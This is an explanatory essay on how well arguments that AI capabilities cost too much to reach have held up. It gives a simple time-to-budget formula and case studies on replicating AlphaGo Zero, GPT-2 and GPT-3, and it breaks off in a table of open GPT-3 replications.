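# The track record of arguments that AI capabilities cost too much to reach

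## What a cost argument claims and how to test it

A cost argument is a claim that an AI capability is out of reach, for everyone or for some group, because of what it costs to train or run the system that has it. People have used such arguments to predict that AI progress would soon stall, that only a few rich companies would have the strongest systems, and that criminals would not have access to them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, estimates that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. It is an open question how long costs that high keep a capability out of reach.

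The simplest cost argument is that a capability costs C dollars to reach, an actor has a budget of B dollars, and B is less than C, so the actor cannot reach the capability.

The claim that a capability's cost, C, exceeds an actor's budget, B, is often true when someone makes it. But people usually mean that the actor will go without the capability for long enough to matter. That also assumes that C will stay above B, that the actor cannot find more money, and that paying C is the only way to get the capability.

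### Whose budget, and which cost

Cost arguments come in three versions. The strongest is that nobody can afford the capability, so progress stops there. B is then the largest sum that any company or state could raise. A weaker version is that only a few can afford it, and B is the budget of someone who can't, such as a university, a start-up, a criminal gang or a poorer country. The third version is that the system exists but is too expensive to run. B is then what an answer is worth to the person asking, for instance the fee a human would charge for the same work, so the same system can be too expensive for a schoolchild but not for a drug company.

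These versions of the argument involve two different costs, training and inference. Training adjusts a model's numerical parameters, called weights, until the model does well on many examples, and the developer pays for it once per model. Inference is running the finished model to get answers, and somebody pays for it every time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* states that pre-training, the most computationally intensive stage, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. It also describes a recent shift towards "reasoning systems", which work through intermediate steps before answering and so use more computation at inference. A model can therefore be cheap to train but expensive to run, so anyone checking a cost argument has to ask which cost the speaker meant.

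The usual unit for both is the FLOP, or floating-point operation. Article 3 of the EU's AI Act defines it as "any mathematical operation or assignment involving floating-point numbers", which in practice means one addition or multiplication on a computer chip. Training compute is the total number of these operations used to train a model. (FLOP/s measures a chip's speed.) *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4 was the first model with a training run above 10^25 FLOP. Dollars and FLOP are not interchangeable, because the price of an operation keeps changing. Some laws set their thresholds in training FLOP.

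### Why the price falls

In 2017 it cost over $1,000 to train a program that could classify the photographs in ImageNet, a standard test set, with 93% accuracy. By 2021 it cost $5, a two-hundredfold drop in four years, or a factor of about 3.8 a year. Pilz and colleagues use this example to show how the price of reaching a fixed capability level falls over time.

Part of that drop came from improvements in algorithmic efficiency, which is how much performance a given amount of compute produces. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an essay from the research organisation Epoch AI, describes these improvements as shifting the curve of capability against training compute to the left, so that the same capability needs less compute. The causes include better network designs and training methods, but the essay attributes much of the gain to better data, which developers now filter heavily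 and often generate.

Hardware price-performance, the amount of computation a dollar buys, accounts for the rest. Pilz and colleagues report that the compute needed for 93% accuracy on ImageNet halved every nine months and that the price-performance of AI chips doubled about every two years. Together, those rates imply that the cost fell by a factor of about 3.6 a year, which is close to the observed fall in price.

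Distillation is a third force. A developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher", and the student gains part of the teacher's ability for much less than that ability cost to develop. According to Epoch AI, DistilBERT, an early distilled language model, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the compute. The saving depends partly on what is counted, since most counts of training compute leave out the teacher. Distillation also requires a stronger model to exist already. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that distillation cannot directly advance the state of the art, though it can speed the spread of advanced capabilities, even from models whose developers keep the weights private.

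### Ways round the price

An actor may not have to pay C at all. Some developers publish their models' weights, as Meta did with Llama 2 in July 2023, and anyone with suitable hardware can then run the model without training it. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by about four months, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The user still pays for inference, so published weights weaken an argument about training cost far more than one about running cost.

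People can also gain a capability through access to a company's model, which the company may sell by the query or give away, or which a customer may resell. The developer keeps some control, because it can charge users, monitor them and cut them off, whereas nobody can recall published weights. Pilz and colleagues also take seriously the possibility that competitors, states or large terrorist groups could steal a model.

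Someone making a cost argument usually prices only the route they have in mind. In *Technology Forecasting*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern sees this as a general failing of pessimistic forecasters, who show that one scenario is hard when a technology needs only one path that works. Sometimes the cheaper path is a different kind of system. By the figures in Pilz and colleagues, training AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, took about 10^20 FLOP, roughly a thousandth of what the language model GPT-3 took. Someone who used the cost of a large general-purpose model to estimate the cost of a biological capability like this one would have guessed far too high.

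A cost argument also depends on the budget, which can rise to meet the cost. AI budgets have risen on a scale that few industries can match. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified in court that the company's spending on computing went from roughly $30 million in 2017 to an expected $50 billion in 2026 (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI to Spend $50 Billion on Computing in 2026, Brockman Says*, 2026). Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. OpenAI's totals include the cost of serving customers, so they overstate what goes into training. Even so, a forecast that treated the 2017 budget as a ceiling would have been too low by three orders of magnitude.

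### How long until a budget suffices

Suppose the cost of a fixed capability level falls by a factor of r every year. After t years it stands at C / r^t. The budget suffices once that figure has come down to B, and solving for t gives

t = ln(C/B) / ln(r)

If a capability costs $100 million and an actor has $100,000, the cost must fall by a factor of 1,000 before the actor can afford it. That takes 6.3 years if the cost falls by a factor of r = 3 each year, and 2.7 years if r = 13.

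Both rates come from published estimates. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses a factor of 3 a year for algorithmic efficiency alone, so a model that needed 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips in 2022 would need about 1,000 two years later. It puts hardware gains at a factor of about 1.3 a year. The higher rate, 13, multiplies that 1.3 by 10, which is the best guess for yearly software progress in Epoch AI's essay, with a range of 2 to 50. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives a higher estimate of 16 to 60.

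Because of the logarithms, the wait is less sensitive to errors in C and B than to errors in r. If the speaker overstated the cost tenfold, correcting it shortens the wait by 2.1 years at r = 3 and by 0.9 years at r = 13. Whether a given model cost $50 million or $500 million therefore matters less than the choice between r = 3 and r = 13.

If the budget also grows by a factor g each year, r × g replaces r. At r = 3, an actor who starts with $100,000 and doubles that budget every year can afford the capability after 3.9 years, compared with 6.3 years on a fixed budget.

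This tool gives only rough estimates. Progress is uneven: Epoch AI calculates that the performance of AI chips per dollar has grown by about 49% a year since 2023, but it was nearly flat until mid-2024 and then roughly doubled when a new generation of chips arrived. New methods may also help small developers, who need the gains most, less than they help large laboratories. In an experiment that Epoch AI describes, replacing an older network design with a modern one cut the compute needed by a factor of 6.3 at 10^15 FLOP and a factor of 26 at 3 × 10^16 FLOP. C also includes staff and data, and a newcomer who can afford the compute still has to know how to use it.

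The same formula, with inference prices, applies to the claim that a system is too expensive to run. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of a given benchmark score has fallen by a factor of 5 to 10 each year.

### A fixed level and the frontier

So far, this section has considered a fixed level of capability. Many cost arguments are instead about whether an actor can match the frontier, which is the best performance that any AI system has reached at a given date. Cheaper computing helps much less with matching the frontier than with reaching a fixed level.

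Pilz and colleagues have a small model that shows why. An investment of i dollars buys an amount of compute b = f_h(i), where f_h stands for hardware price-performance. That compute yields a performance p = f_a(b), where f_a stands for algorithmic efficiency. Put together,

p = f_a(f_h(i))

Both functions improve from year to year, and this has two effects. The investment needed to reach a given performance p falls, so more actors can afford it, which is called the access effect. The performance that a given investment i buys also rises, for the richest actor as much as for the poorest, which is called the performance effect. An earlier paper, *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe, 2020), introduced this distinction for the amount of data a system needs.

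Imagine a large company, a smaller firm and a hobbyist, each with a fixed budget and none yet able to reach Capability X. As efficiency improves, the large company reaches X first, then the smaller firm, then the hobbyist. By then the large company is well past X, so the hobbyist can do X but is still far from the frontier. Heim and Pilz, in *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, call the time between the leader first reaching a capability and many low-resource groups reaching it a "critical period", and expect it usually to be short.

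The time-to-budget formula doesn't work for the frontier, because prices fall equally for everyone and r drops out. Whatever happens to the price of a chip, an outsider can catch up only if its budget grows faster than the leaders' spending.

The model assumes that budgets stay constant, that everyone has equal access to every improvement, and that no one uses anyone else's AI models. Pilz and colleagues then relax these assumptions. Letting budgets change favours the leaders, whose spending has grown fastest. Unequal access to improvements also favours them, since they increasingly keep their best methods secret. Publishing model weights or selling access to models favours those behind the leaders.

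Some tasks also have a ceiling, which lets followers catch up with leaders. Programs have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, for example, so there is little room left to improve. How much a lead matters therefore depends on the capability. If a threat requires only a certain level of skill, someone else's lead does little to reduce the danger unless they use it for defence.

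### Four verdicts and eight cases

A cost argument has *failed* if the price fell to the stated budget or the budget rose to the price. It has been *bypassed* if somebody got the capability without paying the price, for example by downloading the weights. Distillation can count as either failure or bypass. A developer that distills its own model into a cheaper one has lowered the price, while an outsider that trains a model on a rival's outputs has avoided paying it. An argument has *held* if the cost barrier remained. That verdict always includes a date, because an argument that has held until December 2026 may fail in 2027. The verdict is *unsettled* if the evidence is inconclusive, often because a company has not disclosed what it spent. Speakers seldom say how long they expect a barrier to last, so how long it lasted is often more informative than the verdict.

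The eight cases below run from 2017 to 2026. Each has a claim by a named person or organisation, a stated cost and a checkable outcome. These conditions exclude vague claims that AI is expensive, but the cases are still not a fair sample. People remember and write about confident predictions that failed within months, so any list of this kind over-represents them.

*How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get* (Geddes, 1990) shows how choosing cases by their outcome can mislead. Scholars had studied a few fast-growing economies, most often Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico, noticed that all of them repressed organised labour, and concluded that repression helped growth. Geddes plotted labour repression against growth for a much wider set of developing countries, including slow-growing ones, and the relationship disappeared. She argued that cases picked for their outcome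 can explain only the differences among themselves. Eight cost arguments picked this way can therefore help show why one lasted longer than another, but not what share of all cost arguments fail.

A better sample would start from a list that someone else had compiled for another purpose. The writer Dan Luu did this for long-range predictions, taking his forecasters from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists. There is no obvious list of cost arguments, and those that held up are hard to find because people rarely write articles to report that a start-up still cannot afford something.

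## AlphaGo Zero: 1,700 years on a home computer

AlphaGo Zero is a program for the board game Go that DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, described in *Nature* in October 2017. An earlier version, AlphaGo, had learned partly from records of human games and beaten the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. AlphaGo Zero started with only the rules, played random moves at first, and learned entirely by playing against itself. After three days of training it beat the original AlphaGo by 100 games to 0, according to the World Economic Forum's *This Google AI just thrashed its former self at Go* (2017).

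Self-play takes a lot of computation because the program has to produce its own training data. Before each move, AlphaGo Zero explored possible continuations, using a neural network to evaluate about 1,600 positions. The network estimated which moves were promising and who was winning. It then trained on the results of these searches, which improved later searches. A game of 200 moves therefore takes 320,000 network evaluations and produces a single win or loss to learn from. DeepMind also did a longer run, which lasted 40 days and used a network twice as deep. Its 29 million games required about 9 trillion evaluations.

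### Two estimates of the price

Gian-Carlo Pascutto (2017), in *Zero performance*, a post of 20 October to a mailing list for Go programmers, worked out what it would take to repeat the 40-day run at home. He rebuilt the network and timed it on a GTX 1080 Ti, a top graphics card for home computers at the time. The card evaluated 16,000 positions in 93 seconds, so one move of self-play took 9.3 seconds. DeepMind had reported 0.4 seconds. He assumed 200 moves a game:

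29,000,000 games × 200 moves × 9.3 seconds ≈ 54 billion seconds ≈ 1,700 years

Pascutto thought a volunteer project might attract 10 people, or 80 with a lot of luck, and would then take 20 to 170 years. He asked the list to find a factor of 100 he had missed, adding "I'd love to be wrong here."

Nobody found an error of that size. His own first guess had been only 7 years. DeepMind's paper mentioned 64 graphics processors (GPUs), and running them for 40 days equals about 7 years on one GPU. But those GPUs only updated the network. Another reader passed on a claim that thousands of TPUs, Google's own AI chips, had played the games.

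The more useful replies proposed ways to reduce the computation. One programmer, Álvaro Begué, suggested a network with half the layers and half the width, which would cut the work by a factor of about 8. Pascutto added shorter searches, of 400 evaluations a move, which brought the total reduction to a factor of 32. One card would still need 53 years, and ten people would need about five, but he expected ten people to have some results within months. He did not know how much these changes would weaken the program's play. The games would still be useful, because a larger network could later train on them.

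Dan Huang estimated the dollar cost of the same work in *How much did AlphaGo Zero cost?* (2018). DeepMind had not said how many machines played the games, so Huang inferred the number. Playing 4.9 million games in three days, at 211 moves a game and 0.4 seconds a move, would have required 1,595 machines running continuously. With four TPUs in each machine, the run used 6,380 TPUs and cost $2,986,822 at Google's rental price of $6.50 an hour per TPU. The 40-day run had 5.9 times as many games and needed twice the computing per move, which brought its cost to $35,354,222. The commonly quoted figure of $35 million comes from this estimate.

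Both figures are what an outsider would have paid to rent the chips, so they include Google's profit margin but not salaries. They also depend on counting four TPUs per machine. *AlphaGo Zero: an analysis* instead counted one TPU per move and estimated about 2,000 TPUs for the three-day run, which would reduce Huang's $3 million to about $0.9 million.

Pascutto never said the barrier would last. Huang came closer to a cost argument, writing that developing such technology was "still not available to the masses", but he added that knowledge of a particular problem might make it much cheaper to solve.

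### Volunteers, then Facebook

Pascutto started the volunteer project, Leela Zero, anyway. Its project page repeated the figure of 1,700 years and invited anyone with a graphics card to help. Volunteers installed a program that played games on their computers and uploaded the results, and some used free trials of cloud services. *ELF OpenGo* (Tian, Ma and colleagues, 2019) describes Leela Zero as superhuman and as the strongest open-source Go program by April 2018. A sister project used volunteers' computers to train a chess program. Its program beat its first human grandmaster in April 2018, after several months of training, and won a cup for chess programs in February 2019, according to *Reproducibility via Crowdsourced Reverse Engineering* (Tanksley and Wunsch, 2019).

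Tian and colleagues worked at Facebook, which could pay for the computing. Their program, ELF OpenGo, reimplemented AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo Zero. A prototype from April 2018 won all 20 of its games against four professionals ranked in the world's top 30. It ran on a single GPU and took up to 50 seconds a move, while the humans had no time limit. The same prototype beat Leela Zero's network of that month by 980 games to 18. Facebook published the trained model in May 2018, so anyone could then download a superhuman Go program without having to train one.

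To document the method, Tian and colleagues then trained a new model from scratch on 2,000 of Nvidia's V100 GPUs. It reached superhuman strength in nine days. They called this amount of computing unattainable for most researchers, and Facebook AI (2019) likewise said on 13 February that most researchers would be unable to reproduce the results even with the code.

### How KataGo cut the cost

Four months later, in June 2019, David Wu of the trading firm Jane Street trained a program called KataGo to the same level in 19 days on about 27 V100 GPUs. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) reports that KataGo started from random play and trained on 4.2 million games, where ELF OpenGo had needed 20 million. In three matches of 400 games, KataGo won between 60% and 64% of the games against Facebook's final ELF OpenGo model. Wu puts the whole run at 1.4 GPU-years, about a fiftieth of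 the 74 for ELF OpenGo. He also estimates, more roughly, that KataGo learned ten times as efficiently as Leela Zero.

To find the source of the saving, Wu removed one technique at a time and measured how much longer a two-day training run then took to reach the same strength. The largest speedup, a factor of 1.65, came from giving the network more to learn from each game. KataGo's network learned to predict who won, as AlphaZero's did, but also the final score and who would own each point on the board, so a misjudged corner produced an error signal in that corner. Layers that pool information from the whole board gave a factor of 1.60, since the network's ordinary layers process only a small neighbourhood. Adding inputs that Go players care about, such as whether a group of stones can escape capture, along with some shortcuts at the end of the game, gave 1.55.

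Another technique, worth a factor of 1.37, was to vary how deeply the program searched from move to move. The network needs many games to learn to judge who is winning, and those games can be played quickly, but it needs deep searches to learn to choose moves. KataGo therefore searched deeply on a quarter of its moves and quickly on the others, and trained only on the deep ones. Training the network to also predict the opponent's reply gave a factor of 1.30. The last factor, 1.25, came from making the search try unlikely moves and then deleting the failed attempts from the training data, so that the network did not learn to recommend them.

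The six factors multiply to 9.1, well short of 50. Wu thinks 9.1 is too low, because several techniques were still gaining value when the two-day runs ended, and he attributes some of the remaining gap to differences in engineering. He also reports, in Jane Street's *Updates and a New Run*, that after major bug fixes and minor optimisations KataGo passed the level of his earlier one-week run in little more than three days.

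Eric Jang, who rebuilt AlphaGo in 2026, credits KataGo with a 40-fold reduction, compared with Wu's 50-fold. The two numbers have different baselines. The tutorial for Jang's project, *AutoGo*, lists 464,000 chip-hours for AlphaGo Zero and 12,000 for KataGo, and cites Huang for the larger figure. Running Huang's 6,380 TPUs and the 64 GPUs for 72 hours comes to almost exactly 464,000 chip-hours, so Jang is comparing KataGo with the three-day run.

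| Training run | Chip time | Multiple of KataGo's |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, three days (Huang's estimate) | 464,000 hours, nearly all on TPUs | 39 |
| AlphaZero (Wu's figure) | 41 TPU-years | 29 |
| ELF OpenGo (Wu's figure) | 74 GPU-years | 53 |
| KataGo, June 2019 | 1.4 GPU-years | 1 |

The comparison between KataGo and ELF OpenGo is the soundest, because both trained on V100s and they played each other. The comparison with AlphaGo Zero is weaker, because TPU hours and V100 hours aren't equivalent and KataGo has never played AlphaGo Zero.

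### Jang's rebuild

Jang, a former Google robotics researcher, took on the project during a sabbatical. In May 2026 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Eric Jang – Building AlphaGo from scratch*, that what had cost DeepMind a team of scientists and millions of dollars "can now be done for a few thousand dollars of rented compute". The company Prime Intellect had donated about $10,000 of computing. Jang spent about $4,000 of it on exploratory work and about $3,000 on the final run. The final run cost about a thousandth of Huang's $3 million, which means the cost fell by a factor of about 2.4 a year over eight years.

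The code page, Jang's *AutoGo*, reports that the best model wins 77% of its games against the latest stable release of KataGo, which would put it far above the KataGo of 2019. But the page does not state how much search each side used, and Jang told Patel that he had trained the bot he put online against KataGo's own models. A program can learn to exploit one opponent without becoming good at the game. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes programs that beat KataGo by luring it into blunders but that human amateurs can easily beat. Nothing suggests that Jang's bot is that specialized, but a 77% win rate against KataGo is weak evidence of its strength against opponents it didn't train against.

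So the rebuild does not match what AlphaGo Zero did, which was to become strong without a strong player to learn from. The bot's website, AutoGo, describes it as trained from self-play, but at the time of the interview Jang was still checking whether his setup could learn from random play. In *Mastering the Game of Go with Self-play Experience Replay*, Liu and Wang (2026) trained a Go program from scratch with modest computing resources, though it took five months.

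It is also hard to establish whether Jang's bot plays as well as AlphaGo Zero, because DeepMind never released the network. Even a replica might not settle the question. The *Adversarial Policies* paper tried to rate a replica of AlphaZero that evaluated 800 positions a move, and its estimates ranged from the level of the world's top 300 human players to slightly superhuman, depending on how strength was measured.

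### What brought the price down

Better algorithms and engineering account for most of the measured drop in cost. KataGo used 50 times less computing than ELF OpenGo on the same chips, so none of that saving came from faster hardware. At the $6.50 an hour that Huang used for TPUs, KataGo's 12,000 hours would have cost about $78,000, 15 months after he priced the three-day run at $3 million. Under the time-to-budget formula, with costs falling by a factor of 3 a year, that drop would have taken more than three years.

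Leela Zero's volunteers mostly raised its computing budget. They donated a large amount of computing over several years, and the project's relatively inefficient training mattered less because nobody had to pay a bill for it. They also showed publicly that a small start could work.

Faster hardware also contributed later, but it is difficult to isolate how much. Jang says that half as many desktop GPUs from Nvidia's recent Blackwell generation can now do the job of KataGo's V100s. His tutorial gives a provisional figure of 3,000 GPU-hours for his own bot, a quarter of KataGo's total, but some of that reduction came from having KataGo to train against. He found that with such an opponent, his bot needed none of KataGo's special techniques. Jang also says that being first always takes far more computing than catching up.

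Jang credits AI-written code for the low cost, but it mainly saved labour, which neither Pascutto nor Huang had counted. Computing had become cheap years earlier. Jang used two versions of Anthropic's Claude, Opus 4.6 and 4.7, to write code, tune settings and run experiments, which let one person do the work of a team. The models were poor at choosing the next experiment or identifying unproductive lines of work, and he often had to spot faults in the infrastructure himself.

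Read as a claim that superhuman Go was beyond people without a large company's resources, the argument was bypassed in May 2018, when Facebook published its model. It failed in June 2019, 20 months after Pascutto's post, when KataGo reached the same level from scratch. Even if a home graphics card ran at only a tenth of the speed of a V100, KataGo's training would take 14 years on one card, 17 months for his ten volunteers, or nine weeks for eighty. The missing factor of 100 did exist, though part of it comes from aiming at Facebook's model, which had half as many layers as the network Pascutto was trying to copy. Only DeepMind can play against that larger network, so it remains unsettled whether anyone has matched it at a price volunteers could afford.

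## GPT-2 and GPT-3: how long the price of copying kept others out

Nobody objected when volunteers copied AlphaGo Zero, but OpenAI wanted to slow the copying of GPT-2, a language model it announced in February 2019. A language model learns to predict the next word of a text, and can then write by adding one predicted word after another. GPT-2 could continue almost any opening with several paragraphs of fluent prose, and OpenAI feared that people would use it to mass-produce fake news, spam and abuse. OpenAI therefore withheld the full 1.5-billion-parameter model and published one less than a tenth of that size. In what it called a staged release, it then published versions with 355 million parameters in May and 774 million in August, and the full model in November.

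### What people expected in February 2019

OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) acknowledged that "some researchers have the technical capacity to reproduce and open source our results", but did not estimate what a copy of GPT-2 would cost or when one would appear. OpenAI argued that withholding the model "limits the initial set of organizations who may choose to do this" and gives everyone else more time to discuss the consequences. By May it believed that systems like its 345-million-parameter version (later relabelled 355 million) were "well within the reach of many actors already".

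Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the teaching and research group fast.ai, estimated the price of copying GPT-2 a day after OpenAI announced it, in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (Howard, 2019). He started from OpenAI's previous model, which had taken 8 GPUs a month to train. GPT-2 had about ten times as many parameters, so he assumed it would take 80 GPUs for a month. Amazon rented out 8-GPU servers for $7.34 an hour, or about $5,300 a month, so ten would cost roughly $50,000. He doubled that to about $100,000 to allow for trial and error. Someone willing to wait ten months could instead buy 8 graphics cards and a machine to hold them for about $20,000.

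Howard expected a copy to take "at least a couple of months", and he expected small organisations that lacked $100,000 or so to be unable to make one. He thought the price kept out the wrong people, because a foreign government running a disinformation campaign could easily find $100,000, while many of those who might build defences could not. Eric Zelikman, a Stanford student, supported OpenAI's decision in The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* (2019), but he too thought a copy would probably be online within a few months.

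### Two student copies

Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, announced a copy of GPT-2 in early June. He had never before used Google's TPUs or the type of network that GPT-2 is built on. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* (2019), he describes spending about 200 hours and €600 to €800 of his own money. The computing power, which was the expensive part, cost him nothing because Google's programme for researchers lent him larger groups of TPUs whenever he mentioned that he had run out. He ended up with a more powerful machine than OpenAI had used.

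His model had the same number of parameters as GPT-2 but was much worse. The usual measure is perplexity, which depends on the probability P that a model gave to each word that actually came next. For a text of N words,

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ log P(word | all earlier words))

A perplexity of 9 means that the model was on average as unsure as if it were choosing among nine equally likely words. *Addendum*, Leahy's correction to his announcement, gives these results, where lower is better:

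| Test text | GPT-2 | Leahy's copy |
|---|---|---|
| WikiText2 (Wikipedia articles) | 18.67 | 43.79 |
| LAMBADA (last words of long passages) | 8.63 | 109.47 |
| PTB (news text) | 36.51 | 202.29 |

Leahy doubted that his model wrote even as well as the smallest GPT-2, which anyone could already download. He blamed his training set-up, since OpenAI had left out details such as how it adjusted the learning rate. He had also announced the model before measuring it properly. He had planned to release it on 1 July but decided not to.

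A better copy appeared in August. Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two master's students at Brown University with no experience of language modelling, adapted the code of Grover, a similar model from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington. In *OpenGPT-2*, they and their colleagues put the cost of training at about $50,000, the same as Howard's figure before he doubled it. Google again donated the computing, so the students did not pay this amount themselves.

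OpenAI had not released its training data either. It had collected web pages linked from Reddit posts with at least three upvotes, so the students gathered such links themselves, extracted the text and removed near-duplicates. They reported "similar perplexities over most datasets". Comparing perplexities can mislead when two models divide text into different fragments. *Megatron-LM* (2019), a paper from Nvidia, describes a correction for this, but Gokaslan and Cohen didn't need one because they used the same fragments as GPT-2. They made the comparison themselves, and it covers word prediction, not how convincing people found the text. But they published the model, so anyone could try it.

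In its August update, OpenAI reported that it had talked to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, none of which had published a full-size model. Nvidia had trained a version with 8.3 billion parameters. In MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019), Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, called the work "very easily replicable". Several groups that could have published chose not to, so the absence of a public copy before August is weak evidence of what copying cost.

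When OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model in November, it acknowledged that "motivated actors can replicate language models without model release". It had found no strong evidence of misuse. In a survey by Cornell University researchers, readers rated the full model's text only slightly more credible than text from the half-size model that OpenAI had published in August (6.91 versus 6.72 out of 10).

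A nominal copy of GPT-2 took just under four months, and a public copy with similar scores took six. The original weights were public after nine. Howard was right about the price and the minimum delay. He expected groups without $100,000 to go without, but after six months they could get a copy for free because Google had donated the computing and the students released their model.

### The price of a GPT-2 since then

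Training such a model without a donation remained expensive for longer. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who now writes teaching code for language models, estimates that OpenAI trained its model on 32 TPUs for 168 hours. At $8 an hour per TPU, that comes to about $43,000.

In July 2024 Karpathy trained a model of GPT-2's full size in 24 hours on one server with 8 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The run cost $672, according to Best of AI's *Let's reproduce GPT-2 (1.6B)* (2024), a summary of his post. Leahy had spent about the same amount of his own money five years earlier. Karpathy attributed the low cost to better chips, software and data, and warned that his evaluations were not comprehensive.

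The much lower price people often quote for 2024, around $20, is for training the smallest version of GPT-2, which has about a twelfth of the full model's parameters. OpenAI had released that version publicly in February 2019. The programmer Simon Willison described the $20 run in *Reproducing GPT-2 (124M) in llm.c in 90 minutes for $20* (2024). A few days later, in June, he wrote in *GPT-2 five years later* that a "GPT-2 class" model cost around $20 to train.

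Karpathy's next project, nanochat, aimed to match GPT-2's performance without using its design. It measures performance with CORE, a score that combines 22 tests of knowledge, reasoning and language. According to nanochat's *Leaderboard*, the original GPT-2 scores 0.2565, and a training run on a server with 8 H100s counts if it beats that score.

| Date | Run | Time | Cost | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
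| Early 2019 | OpenAI's GPT-2 | 168 hours | $43,000 | CORE 0.2565 |
| August 2019 | OpenGPT-2 | not stated | $50,000 | perplexity |
| July 2024 | Karpathy's full-size copy | 24 hours | $672 | a few tests |
| October 2025 | nanochat | 12 hours | about $290 | CORE, slightly above GPT-2 |
| January 2026 | nanochat | 3.04 hours | $73 | CORE 0.2585 |
| March 2026 | nanochat | 1.65 hours | about $40 | CORE 0.2626 |

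The October 2025 price is based on the server rate of $24 an hour in Willison (2025), *nanochat*. At the same rate, the March 2026 run would cost $40. That run is the last record listed by RepoPilot, a site that summarises code projects. Apidog, a software company, puts its cost at $48, which would require a rate of $29 an hour.

Karpathy calculates, in a passage quoted by Willison (2026), that the cost of matching GPT-2 fell by a factor of about 600 from 2019 to January 2026, or about 2.5 a year. The trend is most reliable between the original model and the nanochat runs, because only those share a measure. A small part of the drop came from rental prices, which were $3 an hour for one H100, compared with $8 for one of OpenAI's TPUs. The rest came from using 24 chip-hours instead of 5,376. In *Beating GPT-2 for <<$100*, Karpathy (2026) attributes the drop to faster chips, more efficient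 software, a better training algorithm called Muon, changes to the network, and FineWeb-edu, a set of web text selected for educational value.

These causes are easier to separate in the later records, because the hardware stayed the same. Between 29 January and 14 March 2026, training time fell from 3.04 hours to 1.65. Lower-precision arithmetic and larger batches of training text brought it to 2.76 hours, and a switch to a dataset from Nvidia brought it to 2.02. An AI agent that ran its own experiments found the changes that brought it to 1.65.

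In a similar contest, people compete to train the smallest GPT-2 to a fixed level of word prediction as quickly as possible on 8 H100s. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reports that the record fell from 45 minutes in May 2024 to 1.43 minutes in March 2026. Training became 31 times faster in 22 months without any new hardware, or more than 6 times faster per year. But contestants tune everything for one small target, and some of their tricks may not help larger models.

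A $40 model that beats GPT-2 on CORE may not match it at writing plausible news stories, the ability that worried OpenAI in 2019. Training on text chosen for educational value should help a model more on tests of knowledge than on writing such stories.

### GPT-3 raises the price a hundredfold

OpenAI described GPT-3 in May 2020. It had 175 billion parameters and could do many tasks after seeing a few examples in its instructions. Chuan Li of the cloud company Lambda soon estimated that training it once would cost $4.6 million, about a hundred times the cost of GPT-2. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word), and GPT-3 trained on 300 billion tokens:

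6 × 175 billion × 300 billion ≈ 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP

Li assumed that one Nvidia V100 chip could do 28 trillion operations a second, so training GPT-3 on a single chip would take 355 years. At just under $1.50 an hour, that would cost $4.6 million, excluding salaries, failed runs and earlier experiments.

Many people concluded that only a few companies could match GPT-3. Researchers at Meta, who later matched it, called such models "difficult to replicate without significant capital". But at a workshop that OpenAI and Stanford University held in October 2020, some participants guessed that a developer would be only six to nine months ahead of its imitators.

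OpenAI kept GPT-3's weights private but sold access to the model, first to approved customers in June 2020 and then without a waiting list from November 2021. Using GPT-3 therefore never required millions of dollars. Only people who wanted their own copy, to study, modify and run without OpenAI's supervision, had to pay to train one.

### The open attempts

The first serious attempts came from EleutherAI, a volunteer group that Leahy co-founded in 2020, a year after his failed GPT-2 copy. In June 2021 two of its contributors released GPT-J, trained on TPUs that Google's programme for researchers had again supplied. It had 6 billion parameters and took about 1.5 × 10^22 FLOP to train, a twentieth of GPT-3's training compute. At Li's rate, that much compute would have cost about $220,000. GPT-J predicted the last word of LAMBADA passages correctly 69.7% of the time, compared with 76.2% for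 the full GPT-3 and 63.2% for GPT-2. It performed about as well as a version of GPT-3 of its own size, so it reproduced the method at a smaller scale.

EleutherAI's GPT-NeoX-20B followed in February 2022. The cloud company CoreWeave supplied 96 Nvidia A100 chips. The model scored 72.0% on the LAMBADA benchmark, still lower than GPT-3.

Meta released OPT-175B in May 2022. It had as many parameters as GPT-3 and scored roughly the same in Meta's own tests. Meta trained it on 992 of its own A100 chips and did not disclose what the training cost. At the speed Meta reported, the 3.15 × 10^23 operations used to train GPT-3 would take about 600,000 A100-hours, compared with 3.1 million V100-hours in Li's estimate. Meta made the weights available to researchers on request for non-commercial use.

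In July 2022 BigScience, a collaboration of about a thousand researchers organised by the company Hugging Face, released BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter model that almost anyone could download. The French state provided computing time worth about €3 million on its Jean Zay supercomputer, and the training used about 1.1 million A100-hours. BLOOM had more parameters than GPT-3 but usually did worse in English, partly because much of its training was on 45 other languages.

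| Model | Months after GPT-3 | Who paid for the computing | Match to GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 12 | Google | level with a small version only |
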